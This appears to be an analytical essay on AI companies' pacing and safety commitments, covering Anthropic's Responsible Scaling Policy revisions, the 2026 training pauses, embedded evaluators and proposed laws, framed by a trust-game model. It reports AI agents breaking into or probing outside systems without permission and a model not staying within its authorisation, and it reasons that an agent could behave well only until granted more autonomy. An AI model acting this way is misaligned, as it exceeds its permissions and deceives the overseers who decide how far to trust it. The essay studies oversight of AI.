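The 2023 policy divided models and precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic committed to stop scaling up its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not yet take the precautions for their level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the later changes, treats this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

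The timing of the pause depended on evidence, and Anthropic had yet to write many of the rules. It compared the system to building an aeroplane while flying it. In the announcement, Anthropic promised to write the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. It activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, but in February 2026 it still described ASL-4 and the levels above it as largely undefined. It is harder to say whether Anthropic broke this promise because in October 2024 it had redefined an ASL as only a set of safeguards, when the term had previously also meant a class of models.

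Anthropic's published version history (2026) lists seven revisions by the end of May 2026. Some made the next step easier. In October 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, Anthropic extended the permitted interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3 safeguards, it changed that level's security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Other revisions added requirements. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

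### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect that day, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic declines to commit to doing the latter on its own.

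In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and some precautions planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to take alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which calls the highest level of model security "currently not possible".

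Anthropic also gave competition as a reason, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. A firm in Fudenberg and Koh's race is in the same position, since it loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival.

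Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It withdrew the promise because it expected that keeping it would become too burdensome, much as the principal in the trust game can foresee that she will want to jump. It considered keeping the promise in name by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

The open change was more honest, but it still showed that the company could take back a promise when conditions changed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post on the change, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. That second conclusion goes too far, because while compliance was manageable, the old policy did lead Anthropic to build better filters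 against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and to activate ASL-3 safeguards even though it wasn't sure its models required them.

### What is left of the promise

Under version 3.0, Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. In the first, it has, or is about to have, a model that could dramatically speed up research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument. Anthropic will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

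So a delay in the first situation can end because the safety work is finished or because a rival catches up. The commitment is firmest when the company has the least to lose by waiting. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board. The same two people decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for the company to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Trust must both approve it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of these assessments and to approve the reviewers.

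That month it also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Every principal in the trust game is also free to pause, but nobody can count on her to do it.

Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for safety work that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one of the goals with a deadline was to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic reported completing this in October 2026, almost three months early. Such goals don't slow anything down themselves, but in Fudenberg and Koh's terms they raise the speed of safety, which makes a slow pace easier to sustain.

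### The other companies, and a promise to the agent

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) requires certain safeguards once a model reaches a given level of capability. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. To do so, it would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind also ties precautions to capability levels, and says that its adoption of them may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

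All three companies have therefore reserved the right to be less careful if their rivals are. This isn't necessarily bad for safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of a race can keep firms moving slowly, but only if they are already moving slowly and can see each other's progress.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have, includes a promise that Anthropic will aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust in it grows. This is a rough schedule for raising the stakes, since autonomy rises with good behaviour, but it has no dates, amounts or tests. The promise is also addressed to the agent, and an agent with bad motives could take it as a reason to wait for more autonomy before misbehaving.

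| Promise | Kind | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if precautions fall behind | Depends on evidence | Anthropic's board |
| Anthropic, 2026: delay while clearly in the lead | Depends on evidence, and lapses if a rival catches up | Anthropic's board, after consulting the Trust |
| Anthropic's Roadmap | Statement of intent, with some dates | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Depends on evidence and on rivals' safeguards | OpenAI |
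| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Depends on evidence and possibly on rivals | Google DeepMind |
| Anthropic's constitution: more autonomy as trust grows | Statement of intent | Anthropic |

None of these fixes a step in advance, and in each case the company that made the promise can change it.

### The pauses of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause AI development worldwide. It said a pause by one company would be easier to arrange but would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. OpenAI said "democratic governments" should set the rules and no single lab or company should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself.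 Critics aren’t convinced*, doubted that Anthropic's call was genuine and thought its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to continue at full speed.

Within weeks, both companies did stop some of their work, after AI agents had broken into or probed outside computer systems without permission during tests and training.

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for completing tasks) that was meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In September, after a further incident, it stopped other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of tools, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. At the end of that month, the Wall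 Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks before resuming.

The companies themselves decided what these pauses covered and when they ended. A short pause is a weak deterrent because an agent who is soon trusted again loses little by a betrayal. It is useful mainly for the changes the company makes in the meantime to the model or the safeguards around it.

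### More work for the models

Claude meanwhile took on much more of Anthropic's own research. In June, Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Anthropic reports that the share of this work that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

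This share is only a rough guide to the stakes, because a model can lead a piece of research without having the means to do much harm. But it grew far faster than any speed limit discussed so far. Even a model that expects to be replaced within six months would wait if the stakes grew more than about eightfold in a year, and this share grew at least 26-fold in six months.

An 11-week METR investigation of how Anthropic uses AI in its research provides some outside evidence that the change is real. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the results, published on 5 November. METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in computing power for training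 as the cause. Human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If that were a good measure of the company's progress, its models should have been improving much more than twice as fast. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and speeding up one task can leave the rest of a project no faster.

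Anthropic had not released the models behind the acceleration, so rivals and customers who looked only at its products would have missed much of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of hidden progress makes a slow pace harder to sustain.

### A threshold that was hard to recognise

The same acceleration tested one of Anthropic's promises. Version 3.0 sets a threshold for AI that can dramatically speed up research. Its working definition is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in overall capabilities.

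METR's estimate of 1.9 is just below 2, and its confidence interval lies on both sides. It also uses the period before October 2025 as its baseline, and not 2018 to 2024. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold, and they did:

- METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold already.

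- Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought that Anthropic had already crossed it, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

- On 9 November, Anthropic wrote of its newly released Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

- A day later, it told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes both documents and points out that they can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole.

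Anthropic resolved the doubt cautiously. It could do so because the consequences were milder than they would once have been. In 2024 and 2025 it had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, once a model meets the threshold, the company must get an outside review if its published risk report leaves out important information. Anthropic also plans precautions at this point, such as keeping complete records of its important development work. It must delay only if it is clearly ahead or if its competitors' safety measures are better. A commitment triggered by evidence can therefore work as written without slowing any developer down.

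The outside review was also limited, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published, though METR could disclose whether anything had been removed. Thezvi noted that Anthropic had removed the analysis of what might hold back further acceleration. Readers learned that METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks, but they could not check its reasoning.

### Attempts to slow the companies from outside

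In September 2026, after the first pauses, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with the access of an employee. He also proposed that industry and democratic governments govern the pace together, and that the United States seek an understanding with China. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed.

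More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh, they urged the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. The letter did not specify how fast development should go.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI followed. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators had started work at Anthropic by the end of November. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi called the pledge excellent but thought it had "not entirely survived contact with reality". He wrote that the companies let evaluators in but don't give them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators can reveal hidden progress to rivals, but they can't stop a training run.

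At the end of September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors.

The laws go further, but mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all call for developers of the most capable models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Companies that sign the EU code also agree not to proceed with a model if they find its risks unacceptable by criteria they set themselves.

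California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish. This makes their promises enforceable, but each developer writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A principal under such a law would have to keep to her schedule only until she published another. Thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the law may not enforce the more ambitious promises.

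In his second essay, Amodei proposed a law that would do more. Companies would have to assess the risks when they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it. Regulators could block any of these steps if the risks were unacceptable. After a large advance in capabilities, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), regulators could extend this period.

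| Measure | What it asks for | Does it fix a pace? |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Government support for tools to slow down | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Access for outsiders | No |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside auditors | No |
| California, New York and EU rules | Published frameworks for managing risk | No |
| Amodei's proposed law | Audits, a waiting period and power to block | Yes, for the use of new models in AI research |

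The proposed waiting period is the only measure here with a minimum length that the company could not shorten, even after good news, though bad news could extend it. The effect of the power to block models would depend more on whether the regulator counted harm to outsiders. Thezvi doubts that tests and audits would constrain companies much, because the major ones already test their models and could learn to write risk reports that satisfy an auditor.

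Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that AI safety experts think it would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Such a ban would limit how high the stakes can get, but not how fast companies may raise them to that limit.

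### What Anthropic did in November

With the second essay, Amodei announced several steps Anthropic was taking on its own. It had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by then. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not yet meet its standards, and limited internal use of another while testing continued. The company had released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks earlier.

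Anthropic also began a trial of a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, researchers may not use the model to make the next generation more capable, but they may use it for safety and security work if Anthropic has found it safe for internal use. This is the first fixed step among the company promises about pace described here. The wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei recommends for everyone, and Anthropic can change it.

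METR described three unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October, so a new one arrived every month or two. A 14-day wait would usually end before the next model was ready, so it would give people time to examine a model but do little to stop each model from speeding up work on the next. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the next model would often be finished before researchers could use the last one to improve its successors.

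The delay to pretraining is also modest. Smaller research projects continued during it, but even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would still have advanced about 1.7 times as fast over the year as it did before October 2025, given 1.9 times the earlier speed in the other 46 weeks. On these figures, progress would "still seem fast", as Amodei had written in September.

### Stopping after harm and slowing after success

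On a favourable reading, these events show that developers can stop even when they lose something by it. OpenAI gave up a planned release. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said the delay also helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

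Investors did not obviously react badly to this. Anthropic had listed its shares earlier in November, and they rose by about 10 per cent on the day the essay came out. One day's price has many causes, but the rise does not support the idea that shareholders would make any delay impossible.

On a less favourable reading, the companies stop only after something has gone wrong and start again within weeks. The summer pauses fit this reading well. The November delay fits it less well if Amodei's account is right. But the delay followed months of incidents and public alarm, and it came the same month Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for accelerated research. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he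 would find this out.

Neither reading fully addresses the problem in the trust game, where the hard part is keeping the stakes low after good behaviour. Pauses that follow an incident are therefore weak evidence about whether a company could keep to a slow schedule. Anthropic's decision in January will be more informative if there are no incidents before then, because the company will have to decide whether its safeguards are good enough when it has strong commercial reasons to conclude that they are.
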